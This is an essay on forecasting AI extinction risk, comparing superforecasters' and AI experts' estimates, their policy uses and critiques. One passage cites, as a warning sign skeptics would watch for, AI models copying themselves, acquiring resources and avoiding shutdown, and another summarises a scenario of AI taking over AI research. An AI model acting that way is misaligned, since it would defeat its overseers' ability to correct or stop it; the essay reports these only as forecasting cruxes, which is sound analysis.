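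*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* extends the superforecasters' side of this calculation to put a monetary value on reducing the risk. It is a personal post, written with help from FRI but not on its behalf. The author uses the population projected for 2100 instead of today's and gets 39.3 million expected deaths worldwide from AI extinction, about 1.5 million of them in the United States. A program that cut the risk by a hundredth, from 0.38% to about 0.376%, would prevent an expected 15,000 American deaths.

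US agencies routinely put a dollar value on preventing a death when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, 15,000 deaths come to $105 billion. Discounting that by 3% a year until 2100 would make the program worth $10.5 billion to the US government today. Someone who cares only about catastrophes before 2050 would value it at $8.4 billion, or about $300 million a year. For comparison, the author cites Ord's estimate that the whole world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

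A government could accept this argument while a charity rejected it. One commenter agreed that some program could probably cut the worldwide risk by a hundredth for less than $1 trillion, which is roughly what that reduction is worth if each life on Earth is valued at $7 million. But a donor can save a life for around $5,000 by paying for malaria nets. To compete with that, the same reduction would have to cost less than about $1 billion, and the commenter was less sure that many programs could do it for that amount.

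In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) uses a similar method and reaches larger sums. By the standard US valuation, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified even if future generations are given no weight. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) cited this result in October 2025. OOMs are orders of magnitude, so the title means that spending should rise more than a thousandfold.

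The superforecasters' figures don't support spending on that scale as easily, because most of the danger they foresaw comes after 2050. They put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 0.03%. By Jones's valuation, avoiding that risk is worth $3,000 per person, or about $110 a year. Including the catastrophes they forecast, counted at the minimum death toll, roughly triples this, but the total is still well under 1% of American GDP per person. Both groups' figures support doing something, but the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year depends heavily on which group is right.

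### How much anyone can reduce the risk

People deciding what to do about a danger need to know how much their efforts would reduce it, as well as how many deaths to expect from it. In April 2026, Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to estimate this in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* Hazem quoted the tournament's 0.38% and 3% and concluded that becoming an AI safety researcher does as much good as giving an average of $5.1 million a year to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives.

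That result used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which Hazem attributed to Samotsvety. In May a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the team's figure was 25%. Hazem added a correction, couldn't say where the 0.75% had come from, and warned that other numbers in the post were probably wrong too. Hazem now endorses it only as a way to show what follows from skeptical assumptions.

With the superforecasters' probability of 0.38%, Hazem's answer falls to about $2.5 million a year, still far more than almost anyone can donate. But not all of the other inputs are conservative. Hazem assumed that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk by 5%. That figure was suggested in a forum comment, and nobody has measured it. The calculation also puts about 90 billion people at stake, most of them not yet born. Counting only the 8 billion now alive would divide the result by about 11, to roughly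 $220,000 a year.

Some people who replied doubted that the work does more good than harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, wrote that it is easy to do harm, for example by overstating one's progress and feeding false hope. Michael Dickens believed that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. If they are right about a given project, a higher probability of disaster makes that project worse, because it multiplies the harm as well as the good.

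### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

Critics of expected-loss arguments object that multiplying a huge loss by an unreliable small probability can justify almost anything. Hadshar lists, for comparison, a forecast from Fodor, who put the risk of AI extinction by 2120 at 0.0005%, less than a seven-hundredth of the superforecasters' 0.38%. Multiplied by 8 billion people, Fodor's figure still gives 40,000 expected deaths. If the calculation also includes the trillions of people who might live in the future, even that figure makes AI more important than most things governments do. The argument leads to the same conclusion at 3%, 0.38% and 0.0005%, so it depends little on the forecasts. It could also be applied to dangers that no government plans for, such as alien invasion, the example used in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

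Economic models can produce equally extreme results. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an ideal government deciding whether to allow AI that would raise economic growth to 30% a year but might kill everyone on arrival. Under moderate assumptions about risk aversion and the value of future consumption, the government should allow it only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is above that limit, and so is the 1% they gave on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070, which fits the model's scenario more closely. An advocate could use this to argue against building such AI at all. But the same model implies that society should give up almost all its consumption to avoid extinction. Few voters would accept that, and readers who reject it have reason to be wary of the 0.28% limit too.

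Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending more on preventing catastrophes. They accept that appeals to the far future would require people today to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that a democratic government can't act on that basis. The $10.5 billion estimate uses their method. It values only the deaths themselves and discounts them heavily, so with Fodor's probability it would fall to about $14 million, and most programs would no longer be worth funding.

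This answers the complaint about enormous stakes but not the one about unreliable probabilities. One chance in 263 is much larger than the tiny probabilities that worry philosophers, and people insure their homes against less likely events. But insurers have records of thousands of fires, whereas nobody can yet check the superforecasters' figure. If it is a hundred times too high, so is every dollar amount that advocates derive from it.

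### Where the participants would spend the money

FRI also asked participants directly about priorities, in one survey before the tournament and one after. Participants divided an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, then the time of 100 new researchers. Finally, they divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything to prevent catastrophes.

Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share on every question in both surveys, except that in the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest part of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and put AI second. They had put AI first on the same question at the start, so months of hearing the case for concern did not raise its priority.

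Hadshar suggests that participants thought existing spending on AI risk was too low, while superforecasters thought nuclear risk should get more in total. Spending at the time fits that explanation. The United States alone spent $5.2 billion on reducing nuclear threats in 2008, at least a hundred times Ord's estimate of worldwide spending on AI risk in 2020.

For a concerned advocate, the way superforecasters divided money and researchers is better evidence that they took AI seriously than the 0.38% figure is, since it shows what they would do about the risk. But participants were dividing resources already set aside for preventing catastrophes, which advocates rarely mention. Their answers therefore don't show whether they would have taken anything from schools or hospitals to add to the total.

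## The view that neither figure should guide policy

Skeptics and people worried about AI disagree about which group to believe, but both treat at least one of the tournament's figures as evidence of how dangerous AI is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued that governments should use neither figure.

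They oppose governments restricting people because of such forecasts, but they don't object to the forecasts as research, or to companies and other private decision-makers relying on them. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a forecast must therefore be able to explain to the public where it came from. Their example is a rule against releasing AI models openly, which would hurt some people and companies considerably to prevent a disaster that may never come.

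### Where a probability can come from

Most estimates of risk come from counting. An insurer works out a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%, a difference the insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate. No country had ever left the euro when Greece seemed likely to in 2015, but Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could still look at failed negotiations or at countries that had withdrawn from international agreements.

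People have tried to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction by counting animal extinctions, past economic transformations such as the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps judge whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

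A good theory can make up for missing records. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers assume that a machine would need about as much computation as a human brain to match one, but even if they are right, that wouldn't show whether people could control the machine. The tournament's results fit this part of the argument well, since the two groups nearly agreed about asteroids and other natural dangers but were far apart on AI.

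The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgment, and the tournament is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of it. They call it the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, which makes the spread of its answers stronger evidence against relying on such judgment. After months of argument, an AI expert at the 75th percentile still gave a figure at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th.

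They also looked at the participants' written reasons, hoping to find models, but found speculation. One example was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the forecasters' hunches deserve no more belief than anyone else's.

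The spread in the forecasts shows that many participants must be wrong by a large factor, but some could still be close to the truth, so the spread alone doesn't prove that neither figure should guide policy. To use the figures, an official would need a way to tell which participants are close, and the obvious way is to look at who has forecast well before.

### Why a good record may not help

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who is very good at predicting elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The person's record on elections would not justify believing this prediction, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to a very different kind.

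They add that even if skill did carry over, a good record could hide a habit of greatly overestimating rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. F is clearly the better forecaster, and they ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of scoring higher.

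The answer depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores zero, and all others score below zero. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower Brier scores are better. For an event with a true chance of 0.1%, the two forecasters score as follows.

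| Outcome | F's log score | G's log score | F's Brier score | G's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't happen (999 times in 1,000) | −0.001 | −0.010 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Happens (once in 1,000) | −6.9 | −4.6 | 0.998 | 0.980 |

When F and G give different forecasts, F nearly always scores slightly better, but G scores much better on the rare occasion when the event happens. F's average lead on these events is small. The two also differ on only about one event in a hundred, because G copies every F forecast above 1%. Averaged over all events, F's lead is about 0.000025 per forecast under the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 under the Brier score.

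Luck affects the scores far more. It typically moves a single score by around 0.3 in either direction, and halving its effect on an average takes four times as many forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to reduce luck's effect on the average to about 0.00003, roughly the size of F's lead. Under the Brier score, it takes about a trillion forecasts to reduce luck's effect to the size of F's lead. If G's minimum were 0.1% instead of 1%, the logarithmic score would require 10,000 times as many forecasts, and the Brier score a million times as many. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare events.

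Their numbers are this large partly because F and G forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on 99 out of 100, and most of the luck would cancel out. A rough calculation then gives about 100,000 questions under either rule. Only the thousand or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter, so an organizer could ask just those. G's answers would imply that about ten of the thousand events would happen, but only about five would. Someone who said 1% when the truth was one in a million would be even easier to detect, because almost certainly none of a thousand such events would happen.

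The gap between the tournament's two groups is also wide enough to test by counting outcomes across many questions. Over 300 questions like the one about AI extinction, the experts' 3% would imply nine disasters and the superforecasters' 0.38% about one. But no such questions have known answers. The tournament had 45 short-range questions across all its subjects, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most forecasting research uses questions where the true answer is between 20% and 80%.

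Karger hopes to approach the problem in steps. FRI could first ask how likely people are to die from lightning this year, which records show, and then how likely they will be to die from it in 50 years, when today's records will be less relevant. Such tests could show who exaggerates small risks in general. It would still be uncertain whether the same people exaggerate the risk from AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the election forecaster is a more serious problem for the tournament than their point about a trillion forecasts.

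### Looking for bias in one direction

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates of AI risk are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can signal commitment. Forecasting as a hobby also overlaps with effective altruism, so it may attract people who already worry about extinction.

They also criticize the logarithmic score, under which a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster who is unsure therefore has reason to choose the high end of their range. This incentive probably had little effect on the tournament's figures, because FRI did not pay participants for the accuracy of their own extinction forecasts.

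Karger has seen signs of bias in both directions. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these dangers, and their absence may have raised the superforecasters' median. Some of the most worried experts may have skipped the tournament to spend those months reducing the danger, which would have lowered the experts' median. Karger thinks this second effect was probably small, since the experts' figures resembled those in earlier expert surveys.

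Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they don't discuss this further. They say the burden of proof falls on the high estimates because people are using them to argue for restrictions on freedom. This is reasonable if the question is whether a 3% or 12% forecast can justify a restrictive law. But a company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that it is safe, and someone who thinks powerful AI should meet the same standard would want to examine the low estimates first.

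Their one-sided approach is harder to defend when they make claims about the danger. They write that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates, but don't consider that the figures may be vast underestimates. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. That claim is also a forecast about AI and extinction, so it needs the kind of support they find missing from everyone else's forecasts.

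They also don't treat the two groups equally. They write that if the estimates deserve any weight, people should use the superforecasters' and not the AI experts', because past research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. But they had just argued that a forecaster's record is no guide to AI extinction, and this research covers the kinds of events on which forecasters can build one. They had also written that training cannot produce good forecasts when there is little evidence.

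They could defend preferring the lower figure by saying that it is closer to the truth if both groups' figures are inflated. But that assumes the true risk is low, and they also argue that nobody knows the true risk. Their argument is more consistent without this preference, but it then rules out a skeptic's use of the 0.38% as much as an advocate's use of the 3%.

### Newer critics

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk responded in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk quoted Narayanan and Kapoor and charted the tournament's forecasts to show how widely such hunches vary. Shendruk argued that combining the forecasts only turns many baseless numbers into one, and that a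 new tournament would just produce a more recent hunch.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the tournament less harshly. They praise FRI for publishing the participants' reasoning, and their strongest criticism is of surveys that report only combined figures. Shendruk also suspects that people in the AI industry benefit from talk of extinction, which distracts the public from the harm AI already does. That may be a reason to discount an estimate from someone at an AI company, but it hardly applies to the superforecasters. Shendruk gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, despite having just quoted him as saying "within the next decade".

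Harford, responding to the same post, raises a problem that would remain even if the forecasts were accurate. He retells the strategist Kees van der Heijden's story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been right, but they hadn't asked whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. Similarly, an official who knew the exact probability of extinction from AI still wouldn't know how it might happen or what to do about it. The tournament participants' written explanations are more useful for those questions than the medians.

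Harford does see an advantage in forecasting smaller AI disasters, such as one that costs a billion pounds or kills a thousand people. People can observe these disasters and may learn something from them about larger ones.

### Acting without a reliable number

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay agreed that the forecasts were unreliable but objected that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

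The two tests can give different answers. A costly precaution that helps only if the danger is real will always fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test, as fire insurance would. The essay gives good reasons to distrust the numbers, but choosing a test still requires judging whether it would be worse to take a needless precaution or to skip a necessary one.

Some people treat not knowing as a reason to do more. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety because he didn't know how worried about AI he ought to be. He had long been more anxious about climate change. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This calculation doesn't require choosing between 0.38% and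 3%, but it does depend on mathematicians being able to lower the risk by that much, which is also a guess.

Another reader pointed out that any of these figures is hard to use for choosing a policy. A policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, but a forecast of extinction already includes whatever precautions the forecaster expects. Scientists can calculate the danger from asteroids if nobody acts, but AI has no clear equivalent, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. In the tournament, some people with low estimates expected governments to keep dangerous systems away from anything critical, so a government can't cite those estimates as a reason not to take that precaution.

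### In defense of numbers

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) responds directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus who had previously worked for FRI, argues that everyone who discusses policy is making forecasts, and that expressing forecasts in words hides how much people disagree. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what various expressions of likelihood meant to them, their answers differed widely.

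People can misread numbers too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. But the figure let other people see that her idea of optimism was unusual.

Hickman also wants forecasters to say how new evidence would change their minds. In one example, a person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. Someone who started at 10% and had expected the attack would move only to 10.2%.

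The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the starting estimate. The mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have spotted it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

FRI had tried this approach with its 22 skeptical and concerned participants. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that learning the answer to the best short-term question they found would be expected to close only about one point of a 25-point gap. The project found one development that would worry both sides. If independent evaluators concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, the skeptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. They gave this only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, but a government could watch for it without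 first deciding which group to believe.

Hickman cites forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a success. Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while commentators still disagreed. Russia invaded on 24 February. These forecasts are impressive, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, where news arrives daily and events soon show whether a forecast was right.

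A better comparison is the risk of nuclear war, which governments have to plan for even though it is hard to forecast. Hickman cites James Acton's remark that forecasting nuclear use is about as hard as predicting a modern US election using only results from before the electoral system changed in 1804.

The two sides are closer than they appear. Hickman thinks the exact spread of p(doom) estimates matters less to policymakers than the warning signs that forecasters identify. Narayanan and Kapoor welcome forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, as long as the definitions are meaningful. They object to a Metaculus question that measured "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance in graduate exams. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of parity before 2040.

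### Karger's case for publishing both figures

Karger, who commented on a draft of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, makes a modest case for publishing the tournament's numbers. He told Rodriguez and Harris that people at congressional hearings and workshops on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. Shared figures give them a starting point, so someone can say they are more worried than the tournament's participants and explain what those participants missed.

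He compares this with surveys that have asked professional forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. The comparison is limited, because official statistics soon show which inflation forecasts were wrong. Still, repeating a survey can show whether opinion is changing, even when nobody can check the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the tournament because a repeat might give different numbers, but Hickman considers tracking such changes one of the main reasons to forecast.

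Karger thinks both groups' figures could be too high, if people can't tell 1% from one in a million, or both too low, so he doesn't assume that the truth lies between them. He suggests trying each figure in turn when making a decision, rather than choosing one or taking a midpoint. If the decision is the same with either figure, it doesn't matter which group is right. If it changes, the person making it should be less confident.

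### What happens when both figures are used

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, did this with the tournament's forecasts about engineered diseases. The specialists here were 14 biosecurity experts, not the AI experts. Clancy asked whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science. Faster science would make people richer and healthier, but it could also bring forward the day when a small group can design a virus deadlier than any in nature.

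He used each group's forecasts to estimate how much this would add to a person's yearly risk of death. He then compared the benefit of spending a dollar on science with the benefit of giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Forecasts used | Added risk of death per year | Benefit of science, compared with giving the money away |
|---|---|---|
| None (no new danger) | 0% | 331 times |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 times |
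| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 times |
| Break-even point | 0.1545% | 0 |

The experts' estimate of the risk is about 18 times the superforecasters', but using it reduces the calculated benefit of science by only about a quarter. Anyone concerned only with these deaths could fund science without deciding which group to trust.

Extinction makes the choice between the two groups' forecasts much more important. Clancy estimated the yearly extinction risk at 0.00016% using the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.0229% using the experts', about 143 times as high. Extinction would also destroy any future humanity might have had, so the answer depends on how much that future is worth, which he measured in years of the present world population's well-being.

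Under the superforecasters' forecasts, speeding up science is a mistake only if the future is worth more than about 19,000 to 91,000 such years, depending on how Clancy modeled health. Under the experts' forecasts, the threshold is only 95 to 472 years. Clancy mentions the economist Tyler Cowen, who has said he expects humanity to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Someone with that view should worry about faster science if the experts are right, but probably not if the superforecasters are.

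Clancy thought there was a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters were closer to the truth. But the experts' estimate of extinction risk is 143 times the superforecasters', so an average that gives the superforecasters three times as much weight is still about 36 times their own estimate. Using that average lowers the threshold to roughly 500 to 2,300 years.

Clancy also thought that the dangerous discoveries might already have been made, or that faster science might produce defenses in time. Allowing for both, he put the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6%. He did not multiply this by the value of the whole future, because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond past experience. He recommended speeding up science and separately funding protection against new dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that make sense across a range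 of estimates, but Clancy used the forecasts to find out where the differences between estimates mattered.

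## Whose forecasts deserve more trust

Anyone who averages the two groups' forecasts, as Clancy did, has to decide how much weight to give each. People who favor the superforecasters usually point to their record, most of which comes from a contest the US government funded between 2011 and 2015.

### The record before 2022

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces Tetlock's interest in forecasting to the 1980s, when he noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. This made it unclear what their expertise amounted to. The government contest let him compare forecasters on a large scale. He and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers, the Good Judgment Project. Each year they picked the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and had them work together. *Asking Better Questions* (2023)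 reports that the project won easily and beat the intelligence agencies' own analysts.

Superforecasters clearly forecast better than ordinary volunteers. Some people reach the top 2% by luck, so the group's scores should have worsened the following year, but they improved. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for other volunteers', so the superforecasters' error was about a quarter smaller. But skeptics about AI need a comparison with specialists, and there is much less evidence for that.

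The best-known claim is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read secret intercepts. A *Washington Post* columnist reported something like this in November 2013, and Mellers, Tetlock and their colleagues later repeated it in an academic article. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review of the evidence, called the claim a common misconception. After a reader's correction, the review added that the study people usually cite for the claim had no group made up only of superforecasters.

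Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, senior staff at Good Judgment, which continues the project's work, confirm in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that the study tested the project's best method, which drew on both superforecasters and ordinary volunteers. That method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts over 139 questions.

The study also combined the two sides' forecasts in different ways. The analysts traded in an internal prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as the group's forecast, but they apparently didn't trade much. The volunteers stated probabilities, and an algorithm then gave more weight to volunteers with better records and pushed the combined forecast toward 0 or 100%.

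Pushing the average forecast further from 50% can help a great deal, because people who each hold a different piece of the evidence can jointly be more confident than any of them is alone. Suppose a group's average forecast is 70% on a large set of questions, and the events happen 85% of the time. Reporting 85% instead of 70% lowers the average Brier score from 0.15 to 0.1275, a 15% reduction in error without anyone in the group learning anything new.

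When the volunteers also traded in a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, while a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Much of the 34.7% may therefore come from the algorithm. Good Judgment's staff reply that superforecasters had their own market the following year, and that it was about as accurate as the algorithm. If so, it would probably have beaten the analysts' market too. That inference is fair, but it combines results from different years and different questions. The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their specialties, so it is weak evidence about people who answer questions in their own field.

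Few other studies have compared forecasters with experts. In the one that technicalities and colleagues considered the best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In an unpublished extension of another study, the only one they found that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, the forecasters were about 3% more accurate. The reviewers also suspected, without much confidence, that expertise would matter more in complex technical fields such as machine learning.

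FRI avoided the pooling problem in 2022 by taking the median of each group. But this record is only a reason to expect superforecasters to do about as well as specialists, or slightly better. An advantage of a few percent in accuracy is a weak reason to prefer an estimate of extinction risk that is eight times lower.

### The most worried participants

In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues give a reason to doubt the forecasters who gave the highest estimates of AI risk. If participants had been weighing evidence as probability theory recommends, four months of sharing it should have brought their forecasts closer together. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the strongest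 believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

The first pattern also has a reasonable explanation. Someone who expects the danger to come from machines far more capable than those of 2022 has reason to give a high probability of extinction by 2100, but no reason to give an unusual estimate of the cost of a training run in 2024. The lack of feedback also affects low forecasts as well as high ones. The six superforecasters who put the chance of human extinction from AI at exactly zero had as little reason to worry about being proved wrong as anyone who said 50%.

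The second pattern is harder to excuse. People often assume that others share their views, and someone who mostly talks to people who fear AI may come to think the fear is common. This is a mistake about people rather than AI, but these participants had spent months reading the other side's reasons. If they still misjudged how many people found those reasons convincing, they may not have understood them very well.

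This pattern is also relevant to the reciprocal scores, which FRI gave participants for how well they predicted each other's answers. The participants who did this best were the least worried about AI. The median probability they gave for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% in the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% in the top fifth of AI experts. For extinction by 2050, the median was 0.002% in the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.03% for all superforecasters, and 0.08% in the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 1.1% for all AI experts.

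This partly restates the journal article's second finding. If the most worried people expected everyone else to be worried, they would have predicted badly, and the top fifth would have been left to calmer people. A skeptic shouldn't count the two results as separate evidence. But people's tendency to assume that others think as they do doesn't explain everything. People who assume this should score best when their own views are typical, and the top scorers' estimates for 2100 were below the medians of both groups.

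Superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and Hadshar thinks this may just reflect familiarity. If so, experts should have had the same advantage in predicting other experts, but superforecasters predicted experts' forecasts just as well. That supports the claim that superforecasters had listened to the case for concern, whether or not it convinced them.

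### The first 38 results

Accuracy on real events is a better test than skill at guessing other people's answers, and some of the tournament's short-range questions now have known outcomes. FRI checked 38 of them in 2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

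However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules do well because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The first rule would also give human extinction a probability of zero every year, and it would be correct until extinction happened. We therefore can't tell from a good score on such questions who would notice a real break with the past.

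The AI questions did involve such a break. AI models scored much higher than either group expected on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long passages (QuALITY). In July 2025, AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. The groups had given these outcomes the following probabilities.

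| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they didn't do well. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' squared error was (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts' was (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. The worst possible squared error is 1. Somebody who knew nothing about AI and answered 50% would have had a squared error of 0.25.

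The results still favor the experts as guides to AI progress. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so a reader who started out undecided would now favor the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the outcomes were independent. All four reflect faster AI progress than people expected, so together they favor the experts by much less than 65 to 1, and perhaps by little more than a single result would.

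On the climate questions, the superforecasters were less wrong than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which suggests that the AI experts' better results came partly from a general optimism among experts about progress in their own subjects.

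FRI also divided participants into four groups by accuracy on these questions and compared their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, luck affects the scores enough to hide a moderate link, so the result doesn't show that skill is irrelevant. But it does weaken the argument from reciprocal scores, which depends on the assumption that people who predict other forecasters well also predict events well. The participants who were best at predicting each other were less worried than the rest, but FRI found no such pattern for accuracy on events.

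### Later forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters kept underestimating AI after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that superforecasters and the general public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much.

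Todd's own forecasts for a panel that FRI runs show how large the errors were. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted less, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a difficult programming test he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the average, and AI reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July.

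Specialists made some of the worst forecasts. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so the conclusion supports his view, but he reports his own misses along with everyone else's. People who expected even faster progress have overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about a year. In February 2026, two of its contributors compared its predictions with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).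 They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, and raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Their scenario's error was smaller than that of most superforecasters over the same period.

### From AI progress to extinction

People who underestimated AI's progress could still be right about whether it will kill everyone. Tournament participants who gave low estimates of that risk doubted that the recent pace of progress would last, and they were wrong. But they also argued that killing everyone would be difficult, and AI winning a gold medal in mathematics has little bearing on that argument.

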